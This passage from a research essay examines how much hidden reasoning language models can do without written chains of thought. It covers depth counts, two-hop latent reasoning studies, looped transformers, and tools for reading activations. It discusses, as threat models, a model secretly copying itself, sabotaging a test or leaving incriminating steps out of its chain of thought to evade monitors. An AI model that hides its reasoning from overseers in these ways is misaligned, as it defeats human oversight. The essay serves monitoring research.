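Depth has grown slowly. Across these models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth would increase by about 22% a year. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about 23 years to raise depth a hundredfold, while feeding back 100 vectors would achieve the same increase with a single design change.

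Two models have far more depth per layer than the others. In the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, each of the 61 layers twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But the routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't hold or develop a plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure and suggest a better one might give more weight to steps that do more computation.

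Kimi-K3 is harder to dismiss. It uses a form of recurrent block in place of some of its attention, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. It is still a moderate increase, which may seem odd given that the formula for recurrent blocks grows with every token. The reason is that some recurrences have shortcuts. In Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, the update of the running state $h$ is linear, with $a_t$ and $b_t$ computed from the current token's vector:

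$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t$$

Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

$$h_{t+1}=(a_{t+1}a_t)\,h_{t-1}+(a_{t+1}b_t+b_{t+1})$$

A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing 32,768 tokens in 15 rounds. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba has only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer, even when the software runs it one token at a time. So a recurrent loop in a model's code does not by itself show that the model can do long opaque computations.

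### One model, four counts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 for the small Gemma model, while Sheffield and colleagues calculate 1,954 for the same model. The second figure is lower because Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. They also let more operations run in parallel.

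An older count uses much larger units, including only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?*, Fabien Roger defines when an AI system still relies mainly on text. Part of the definition is that every path of more than 100,000 serial operations must pass through words or pieces of words that make sense to at least some readers. Each attention block has two such operations, as does each feed-forward block, so one pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400. GPT-3 could run through its layers about 250 times without writing a word and still be within the limit. For comparison, Roger notes that if a human neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a brain could do 100,000 operations in a row in 100 seconds.

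The table applies each method to the small Gemma model, first as it is and then with 100 fed-back vectors.

| What the count includes | Ordinary model | With 100 vectors fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 2,626 |
| Heavy operations, as Roger counts them | 104 | 10,504 |
| Gates, as Sheffield and colleagues count them | 1,954 | about 194,000 |
| Gates, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them | 4,490 | about 450,000 |

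In Roger's units, the model with 100 vectors is at about a tenth of Roger's threshold, and it could feed back about 960 vectors before crossing it. Comparing the last number in the table with the same threshold would put the model more than four times over it.

Ratios are more reliable than raw counts because 100 vectors multiply the depth by roughly 100 whichever counting method one uses. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs state their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. OpenAI has given a ratio for its Astra model, "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but GPT-4's design isn't public either.

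### How low a limit would have to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to generous limits. In remarks quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Irving reports asking experts on circuit complexity about such arguments. They agreed that to get much out of limiting a circuit's depth, "you have to bound it very low". Irving calls a depth limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

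Irving doesn't specify hundreds of what. The post that quotes the remark assumes layers, because existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations. If so, Irving and Roger disagree widely. At four heavy operations per layer, 100,000 operations allow 25,000 layers, and Irving thinks even a few hundred are too many to offer much protection.

Some theory supports Irving. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can solve problems that, if standard conjectures hold, a transformer of fixed depth can't. One such problem is deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. This can be done in few rounds by finding every pair of points at most two links apart, then using those results to find every pair at most four links apart, then eight, and so on. Twenty rounds cover a path of a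 million links. So a task that would take a person a million steps may need very little serial depth from a machine that can do enough in parallel.

Other tasks probably don't compress like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning when each action has uncertain effects. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can solve this problem in general. Sheffield and colleagues expect the most worrying plans to be of this sort. A model can consider many strategies at once, but to start a secret copy of itself inside a company, for example, it would eventually have to settle on one and keep revising it.

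Neither theorem establishes which kind of problem a real plot against human overseers would be, and both concern inputs that grow without limit. Irving seems right that no particular threshold is well justified, since the theory gives no reason to call 4,490 safe and 450,000 dangerous. But his objection applies less to comparisons between models. A design that multiplies opaque depth by a hundred removes a constraint the previous model had, even if nobody knows how much protection that constraint gave.

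Depth is also only an upper limit on how long a hidden chain of computation could be, and a model may never learn to use most of that length. For instance, the loop in the model that only repeats the last word of its prompt adds depth without any reasoning. Depth doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel, either. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that it barely distinguishes a single recurrent model from a large group of them that exchange vectors, although the group could do far more hidden computation.

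Hidden reasoning can also improve without the ceiling rising. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training gives them a lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, likewise reports a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without a chain of thought. So even if a company kept its models' depth constant for years, each new model could need to write down less of its reasoning.

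## Reasoning within the activations of an ordinary model

An ordinary transformer, with no loop and no stored vectors, can still do thousands of operations in a row within a single pass. Researchers have studied how models use these operations mainly through two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, completing "The capital of the birth country of Pelé is" takes one step from Pelé to Brazil and another from Brazil to Brasília. A model that answers immediately has either worked out the country in its activations or reached "Brasília" some other way.

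### From Pelé to Brasília

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the missing middle step inside six open-weight models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and read the models' vectors with a method called Patchscopes. To find out what the vector for "Pelé" contains after layer 9, for example, they would copy it and run the same model on an unrelated prompt that lists a few names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder. They would put the copied vector in the placeholder's position, and the model would continue the pattern by describing whatever the vector represents. If it describes Brazil, the vector for "Pelé" already held the country.

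Their results suggest that the model works in three stages. In the early layers, the vector at the end of the name starts to encode the intermediate answer. In the middle layers, attention carries information from that vector to the last word of the prompt. In later layers, the vector at that word starts to encode the final answer. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became readable.

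| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer, when the model is right | Final answer, when the model is right | Intermediate answer, when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

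The wrong answers in the last column all come from questions where the model could recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues think the model often failed because the intermediate answer appeared too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. Four of the six models fit this explanation, but in the other two the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong than when it was right.

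Finding "Brazil" in a vector also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Patchscopes found the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong, so it was often there without leading to the right answer. Better evidence comes from copying a late vector back to an earlier layer, which fixed up to 66% of the wrong answers, though a question counted as fixed if any choice of the two layers worked.

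*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar handover using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from a middle layer to show which word the model would write if it stopped there. After layer 5 of the model it examined, the probability of the word naming the second relation ("capital" in the Pelé question) began to fall at that word's position, and the probability of the final answer rose.

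Models can follow a chain of facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) found that a small transformer learned to copy facts into place in its first layer and then follow one link per layer, so a chain of $k$ links takes $k+1$ layers. A method that needs fewer layers exists in theory, but training tended to produce the one-link-per-layer method. At that rate, a 61-layer model could follow a chain of 60 links. Real models do far worse with facts they have to recall from training.

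### Ruling out shortcuts

A model could complete "The capital of the birth country of Pelé is" with "Brasília" without identifying Brazil. It may have seen Pelé and Brasília mentioned together in its training text, or it may guess a well-known capital. Biran and colleagues tested for this by deleting parts of the question. If a model still gave the right answer to "The capital of the birth country is" or "The capital of Pelé is", they dropped the question for that model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues went further and excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

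But nobody can search a modern training set well enough to be sure. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by using invented facts. The researchers trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on statements about 693 fictional couples, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the couples, the training also included the combined question, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" The researchers then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 couples.

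The models had learned the separate facts and could mostly combine them in writing. Without writing, all four did no better than chance.

The Bizet example from the four-layer model suggests that the model may have failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, but it still failed. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the model should have scored around 50% without any help. So the order in which facts are stored is only part of the reason models need to write out intermediate steps.

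The researchers speculate that the two facts may teach the model different vectors for the intermediate answer. From the first fact, it learns to produce a vector that makes it write "Hay". From the second, it learns to look up a birthplace when it reads "Hay". Writing the word would turn the first vector into the second, which would explain why the model succeeds when it writes out the intermediate answer.

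The models did better under other conditions. They could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. In that experiment, the Llama model learned, for instance, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the combined questions, about a third of the share it had the facts to answer. Because Nadia doesn't exist, no earlier text could have linked her name to the answer. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent reasoning, and no other explanation seems likely.

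A model can also reason and take a shortcut at the same time. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. So even when a model can do the reasoning, a particular answer may come from memory.

### How many steps fit

Latent reasoning seems to develop late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model that learned a set of birth years could recall at least 99% of them when asked directly. When the question required going through a second person first, most models scored close to chance. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Hybrid designs that combined attention with recurrent branches weren't reliable at the second step either, so architectural recurrence is neither necessary nor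 sufficient for latent reasoning.

Larger commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tests them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right without writing anything first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

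These numbers follow a simple pattern. If a model knows all the facts, a two-hop question requires it to join facts once, and a three-hop question requires it to do so twice. If each join succeeds with probability $c$, the two success rates should be $c$ and $c^2$:

$$0.60^2=0.36,\qquad 0.31^2\approx 0.10$$

The measured values were 0.34 and 0.07. If the pattern held for longer chains, Gemini 3 Pro would get through a ten-hop chain about 1% of the time, since $0.60^9\approx 0.01$. This is a rough extrapolation from two points per model, and the questions in the two sets differ. But it suggests why a model with enough layers for a long chain can still need to write out intermediate results. Even a small failure rate at each hidden step compounds quickly, and writing down an intermediate result lets the next step start from it directly.

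*Omanic* (2026) found that when a model could answer every step of a question separately, it still got the whole question right only about 60% of the time if it had to reply directly.

### Converting hidden reasoning into minutes

Counting hops works for chains of facts, but most reasoning doesn't divide into such clear steps. A no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated it from easy maths problems, using a method that the evaluation group METR had developed for longer tasks.

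The method fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a problem takes a person time $t$, the chance that the model solves it is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, since $p$ equals one half when $t=h$. Suppose a model immediately solves 90% of the problems that take people 30 seconds, 50% of those that take two minutes and 10% of those that take eight. Its horizon is two minutes.

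Greenblatt asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate how long each problem would take a median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. No one timed people on these problems. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to Greenblatt, but if they are all twice as long as they should be, the horizon is too. That error would not change a comparison between two models, because it would affect both equally.

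A time horizon in minutes is also a poor measure of the length of the hidden chain, because a model can do in parallel some of what a person does step by step. A model might therefore gain a longer time horizon by doing more at once, without following a longer chain. Balesni and colleagues similarly argue that experiments that gradually removed the written steps from a model's arithmetic worked well partly because arithmetic can sometimes be done in parallel. Two-hop questions are a narrower but stricter test, because the second lookup can't start until the first has finished.

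Both measures rely on the model's accuracy when it isn't allowed to write its reasoning, which an outsider can check without seeing the model's design. But a model can also answer correctly without latent reasoning. It may have memorized the answer, the test may have been in its training data (contamination), or it may have used a shortcut, such as picking the most common answer to that kind of question. Changing the numbers in a maths problem, or inventing the facts, removes much of this doubt. The answer should also be short, because each token of a long answer gives the model another pass and a place to put an intermediate result. Even meaningless filler tokens can sometimes help.

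The test can also miss latent reasoning. If Balesni and colleagues had stopped after their first experiment, they would have concluded that GPT-4o couldn't combine two facts in its activations at all.

### What makes models need less text

By November 2026, OpenAI was studying how choices during a model's development affect this ability. Pachocki and colleagues tracked two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model performs without written reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well it can shape the reasoning it does write. A model with high no-CoT capability doesn't need to write an incriminating step, and one with high controllability might be able to leave that step out of its written reasoning.

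The first proxy improves with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands after its initial training on text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens a probability $p_i$, its perplexity on the text is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity might go with better latent reasoning because people leave out steps when they write, although the correlation alone doesn't establish this explanation. For example, an article might mention "the capital of Pelé's birth country, Brasília" without naming Brazil, and a model that can combine the two facts in one pass will predict "Brasília" better than one that can't.

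OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their base models. In a December 2026 post, draganover collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and no-CoT time horizons. draganover wants all leading companies to publish how the two relate, as OpenAI has done. The link is awkward for safety because lowering perplexity, which developers have always tried to do, weakens monitoring. They can't simply stop, as they could if the cause were a reward for tidy-looking reasoning.

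It is unclear how much of the effect comes from perplexity itself. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger and have more layers, and any of these three differences could help a model reason without text. This uncertainty matters more for intervening than for forecasting, since perplexity tends to fall as size and layer count rise.

Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover cites the reported looping of layers in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one change that could add to the effect of lower perplexity.

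Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase the second proxy, controllability. This is less reassuring than the results OpenAI reported in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which tested 13 models on over 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

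In the March results, more reinforcement learning seemed to help by lowering controllability, which fell by more than a factor of ten in one open-weight model as it trained on maths. The November study found that reinforcement learning can also raise controllability, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards or which model it starts from. The March scores therefore may not hold for later models.

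OpenAI concludes from the two proxies that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, but acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect. They measure what a model could leave out of its text. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning by default, and one that can follow an instruction to avoid a word may never try to hide anything. The proxies are therefore more useful as an early warning than as an estimate of how much monitors miss today. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations had addressed the concern more directly by measuring whether a monitor reading the text could tell what a model was doing.

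### Readable text with fewer steps

Latent reasoning can make a chain of thought cover less of what the model did, even though the sentences are no harder to read and can still be true. *Physics of Language Models* observes that latent reasoning and written reasoning multiply. If each written step covers two hops instead of one, the same amount of text can in principle hold a chain of reasoning twice as long.

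If a model writes down the result of every step in a twenty-step plan, a monitor has twenty places to notice something wrong. A model that can do two steps at a time in its activations needs to write only ten of those results, and one that can do four needs to write only five. The monitor would see a shorter argument with larger jumps between its lines, which is also how competent people write. The text would not show whether a missing step was harmless arithmetic or the reason for sabotaging a test.

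A long plan would still show up in the written reasoning, since at current success rates a model can't complete many hidden steps in a row without making a mistake. Short omissions are a more immediate concern, like the unmentioned influence of the patient's sex in the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues. To know whether a consideration's absence from the written reasoning is evidence that the model didn't use it, a developer would have to test whether the model can use it without writing it down. A general score for performance without chain of thought doesn't settle this, because it averages over tasks that have little to do with that consideration.

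### Reading the vectors instead

If a model's text omits a reasoning step, an overseer can try to find it in the model's activations. The oldest tool for this is a probe, a small network that researchers train to predict one chosen fact from the activations.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations already encode its final answer when it starts to write. The researchers trained a probe for each layer of two Qwen models and tested the probes on 12 kinds of task. One was parity, which involves deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models wrote out their count, and at each step a probe predicted the final answer. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model reached the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probes could roughly predict the answer from the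 start, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern-matching rather than a worked-out plan.

This is good news for monitoring on tasks like parity, where the model needed the written reasoning to reach the answer. But the researchers could also use these signals to spot problems that didn't need it. Qwen3-32B could skip written reasoning on up to 16.2% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy, so the chain of thought was not what produced the answers to those problems.

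A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Someone first has to suspect that a model's activations encode, say, whether it is being tested, and then collect examples with known answers. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or in a form the probe can't detect. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it, as with the country in the wrong answers that Biran and colleagues studied.

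Natural language autoencoders are meant to work without a question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method and tried it on three Claude models, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recounts. One language model, the verbalizer, turns a vector into an English description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. If $h$ is the vector and $z$ is the description, the error to be reduced is

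$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The idea is that a description has to contain what was in the vector, or the reconstructor would have nothing to work from. The descriptions turned out to be readable and informative, although the training didn't directly reward either. They also contained false claims about the text that the model had been reading, and further training didn't make these less frequent.

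It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose the verbalizer describes the vector for "Pelé" as "a Brazilian striker, in a newspaper report from 1970". There is no newspaper report, but "a Brazilian striker" may be enough to recreate most of the vector, so the invented detail costs nothing. Scores can also look better than they are. Vectors from the same layer often resemble each other, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore rescales the similarity between the original and the reconstruction:

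$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstructed vector, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched original vectors. If the floor is 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 is only halfway from chance to a perfect match.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more basic objection that a description can be good enough to pick out the right vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. "The model is recalling Brazil in order to name its capital" might lead to a near-perfect reconstruction even if the model had jumped from Pelé to Brasília by a memorized shortcut and never used the country. Šekrst and Geld compare this to chains of thought, where people also treat text that accompanies a process as a report on it. They are right that a good reconstruction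 doesn't prove a description correct, but an overseer can still use the description as a lead and test it, for example by replacing Brazil with Argentina inside the vector and checking whether the answer changes to Buenos Aires.

Researchers can measure whether the leads are any good. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for things a model might leave out of its text: knowledge it hasn't stated, a misleading hint it followed, and a result it made up without saying so. They improved performance by letting the verbalizer read several layers and positions at once. This makes sense because in two-hop questions, the country first appears at the name, and the capital appears several layers later at the end of the prompt. They also reduced the number of false claims. All their test scores rose early in training, but some fell again as training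 continued, so a developer can't assume that training the verbalizer longer will make it better at catching what the text omits.

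## Running the same layers several times for each token

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token, and current models can rarely combine more than two or three remembered facts in that single pass. A looped transformer sends a token's vectors through some of its layers again before it outputs the next token, so it does more computation with the same weights. This is a mild form of architectural recurrence, and press reports say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it.

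### Opening layers, a loop and closing layers

The parts are easiest to see in Huginn, the model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* in 2025. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. A core of four layers then updates a second set of vectors, the state $s$, which starts as random noise. After $r$ loops, two closing layers, the coda, turn the state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. Writing $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three parts:

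$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

$R$ has the same weights on every loop. It also receives $e$ every time, which helps keep the loop stable. Huginn stores only eight layers, but with 32 loops each token goes through $2+4\times 32+2=132$ layer applications.

Some designs have no separate opening and closing layers. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. Designs also differ in the order of the repeats. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes repeating a stack as a unit from repeating each layer before moving to the next.

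The order can decide what a model is able to work out. In the four-layer model that had to write "Bizet", layer 3 identified the composer of *Carmen*, but layer 2 stored the birth year. Suppose layers 2 and 3 now run twice as a unit, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Layer 3 finds Bizet, the second run of layer 2 supplies the date, and the model can write "1838" straight away. If each layer repeats on the spot, the order is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. Both runs of layer 2 are over before layer 3 has found the name, and the model still has to write it down. The two versions have the same depth and the same weights. (Training could get around this by storing both facts in one layer.)

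### Why the text doesn't make the loop longer

Each loop usually keeps its own keys and values in the KV cache, so the second loop on a new token reads what the second loop saved for earlier tokens. This makes the looped model equivalent to a deeper ordinary transformer in which some layers share weights. It has the same limits, so the first loop on the next token starts from a written word rather than from the final state of the previous token's last loop.

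Hidden depth therefore grows with the number of loops and hardly at all with the length of the text. The small Gemma model has an opaque serial depth of 4,490 by the count of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If engineers ran all its layers twice, the figure would be

$$19+2\times 4{,}459+12=8{,}949$$

The figure would stay the same whether the model wrote ten words of reasoning or a thousand, because the model produces a readable token after every second pass through the layers. Feeding back 100 vectors in place of words brought the same model's figure to 450,390. Designs that share one cache between loops can be exceptions to this pattern.

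### How a model knows when to stop

The simplest method is to fix the number of loops in advance, as Nanbeige's developers did. Geiping and colleagues instead trained Huginn with a random number of loops for each text, so that it would work with many different loop counts and whoever runs it could choose one. They also tried stopping the loops automatically once another loop barely changed the model's prediction of the next token.

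Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a gate to make this decision in their Ouro models. After loop $t$, the gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)$$

and the model stops once this passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first three loops, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7 the model stops after three loops, and with a threshold of 0.5 it stops after two. The operator can change the threshold without retraining anything.

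### What repetition can replace

The basic idea dates from 2018, when the Universal Transformer applied one layer repeatedly. Since then, the evidence about what the repetition is useful for has changed.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with deeper ones that had separate weights for every layer. A single layer scored 0% on adding 32 three-digit numbers without written steps. The same layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%, against 100% for a model with 12 different layers, so the task needed depth but very few weights.

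They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the table, lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give accuracy in percent. The "closed-book" questions test recall, while the "reasoning primitives" are artificial tasks that a model can solve only from information in the prompt.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
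|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 different layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping recovered less than half of the perplexity lost by removing layers, but on the reasoning primitives the looped models beat the model with 24 different layers. The likely reason, which Zhu and colleagues found in small test models, is that looping made models much better at combining the facts they had memorized. It did not change how many facts they could memorize, which was about two bits per parameter with or without looping.

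Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate a chain of thought. If an ordinary transformer reaches a result by writing $m$ tokens of reasoning, a looped model with slightly more layers and slightly longer vectors can reach the same result in $m$ loops, provided its input ends with $m$ blank tokens. On each loop, it computes the token the ordinary model would have written next, puts that token's vector in the next blank and leaves the other blanks unchanged. After $m$ loops, the blanks hold the entire chain of thought, and none of it has been written as text.

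The construction needs one loop for every token it hides, so a model with four loops could hide only four tokens, while reasoning models write thousands. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Each loop accomplishes more when the work splits into parallel parts. In another construction, a one-layer model combines $n$ elements in about $\log_2 n$ loops.

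### From 32 loops to two

Huginn was an attempt to do this at scale, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens of training text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives Huginn's average number of loops in training as 32. Geiping and colleagues also tested it at 64 loops. This was a smaller change from training than the average suggests, because the number of loops was drawn at random and was occasionally far above 32.

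Looping clearly helped. Geiping and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same data, and after 180 billion tokens Huginn was about five times as accurate as that model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But Huginn used roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Their tables include a version of OLMo 2 of that size trained, like Huginn, on 800 billion tokens. Huginn did better on GSM8K with worked examples, scoring 43% against OLMo 2's 32% by the more lenient scoring, but worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with 31% against 59%. The training data differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Saunshi and colleagues found the same split between reasoning and recall.

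Ouro came later in 2025, with far more training (7.7 trillion tokens) and far fewer loops. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the training loss, and cut the number to four. The 1.4-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Qwen3's ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks. It did much better on MATH500, 82% against 60%, and worse on MMLU, 67% against 73%. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 5.6 billion once, so Ouro saved memory but not computation.

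*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token. It uses only two loops, running each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next. According to Raschka, *SMELT* (2026) has since scaled two-loop models to 54 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

### What a loop costs

The table compares three ways to build a model and shows what looping saves. Its numbers are multiples of the values in the first column and exclude the embeddings.

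| | 32 layers, once | 32 layers, twice | 64 layers, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Facts the weights can hold | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computation per token | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| KV cache | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden depth | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A second loop takes as much computation as a second set of layers, and as much cache memory too unless the loops share a cache. Looping saves only the memory needed for weights, which is useful on a phone, where memory is short. A company training a very large model usually runs out of computation before memory, so if it has to do the extra computation anyway, it would rather have the extra weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the long-standing problem with looping, since given $N$ times the computation, a model with $N$ times the parameters has usually outperformed one with $N$ loops.

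Later loops are also worse value than early ones. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of effective depth $D$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha\log D+\beta$$

Going from one loop to two, two to four, or four to eight therefore gains the same amount, but each step takes twice as much extra computation as the one before.

In Loopie, Gao and colleagues offset the extra computation of repeating layers partly by using hardware more efficiently. They took a design with 48 layers, kept 24 and ran each twice. Training software has to hold intermediate results in memory for every stored layer, so this halved the memory needed. That let them process twice as much text at once on each chip, which made training faster, and they used the time saved to train a larger model with 27 wider layers. After about 600 billion tokens, it overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that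 took the same time to train.

Calling this comparison "compute-matched" is generous, because Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the model it was compared with, in the same number of hours. The comparison is fair for a company that rents chips by the hour, but it doesn't establish that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one.

Stricter comparisons give mixed results. SMELT matches computation, training text and total parameters. It offsets the second loop's computation by making the vectors shorter, then recovers the lost parameters by adding experts, the optional feed-forward parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Raschka reports that it needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) found that two-loop models were slightly worse than otherwise identical ones in which each loop had its own weights. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture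 of Experts* (2026) found that a looped model with four or five loops matched one twice its size on reasoning tasks but did worse overall. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says that in most other recent work, looped models do worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. Two well-designed loops seem to be roughly competitive with ordinary layers, and perhaps a little better, which supports using two loops but gives little reason to use thirty.

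### Why more loops go wrong

Models with many loops are also hard to train. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the first 2,000 training steps of a six-layer model run with different numbers of loops. The model learned more slowly with nine loops than with six. With twelve, its loss stopped falling and stayed high while its vectors kept growing.

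The growth has a simple cause. Every layer adds something to a token's vector. Different layers add things that point in different directions and partly cancel, so $M$ of them lengthen the vector by a factor of only about $\sqrt M$. A repeated layer tends to add nearly the same thing each time, so $H$ loops lengthen it by a factor of about $H$. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, therefore multiply each addition by

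$$\gamma=\frac{\lambda}{H\sqrt M}$$

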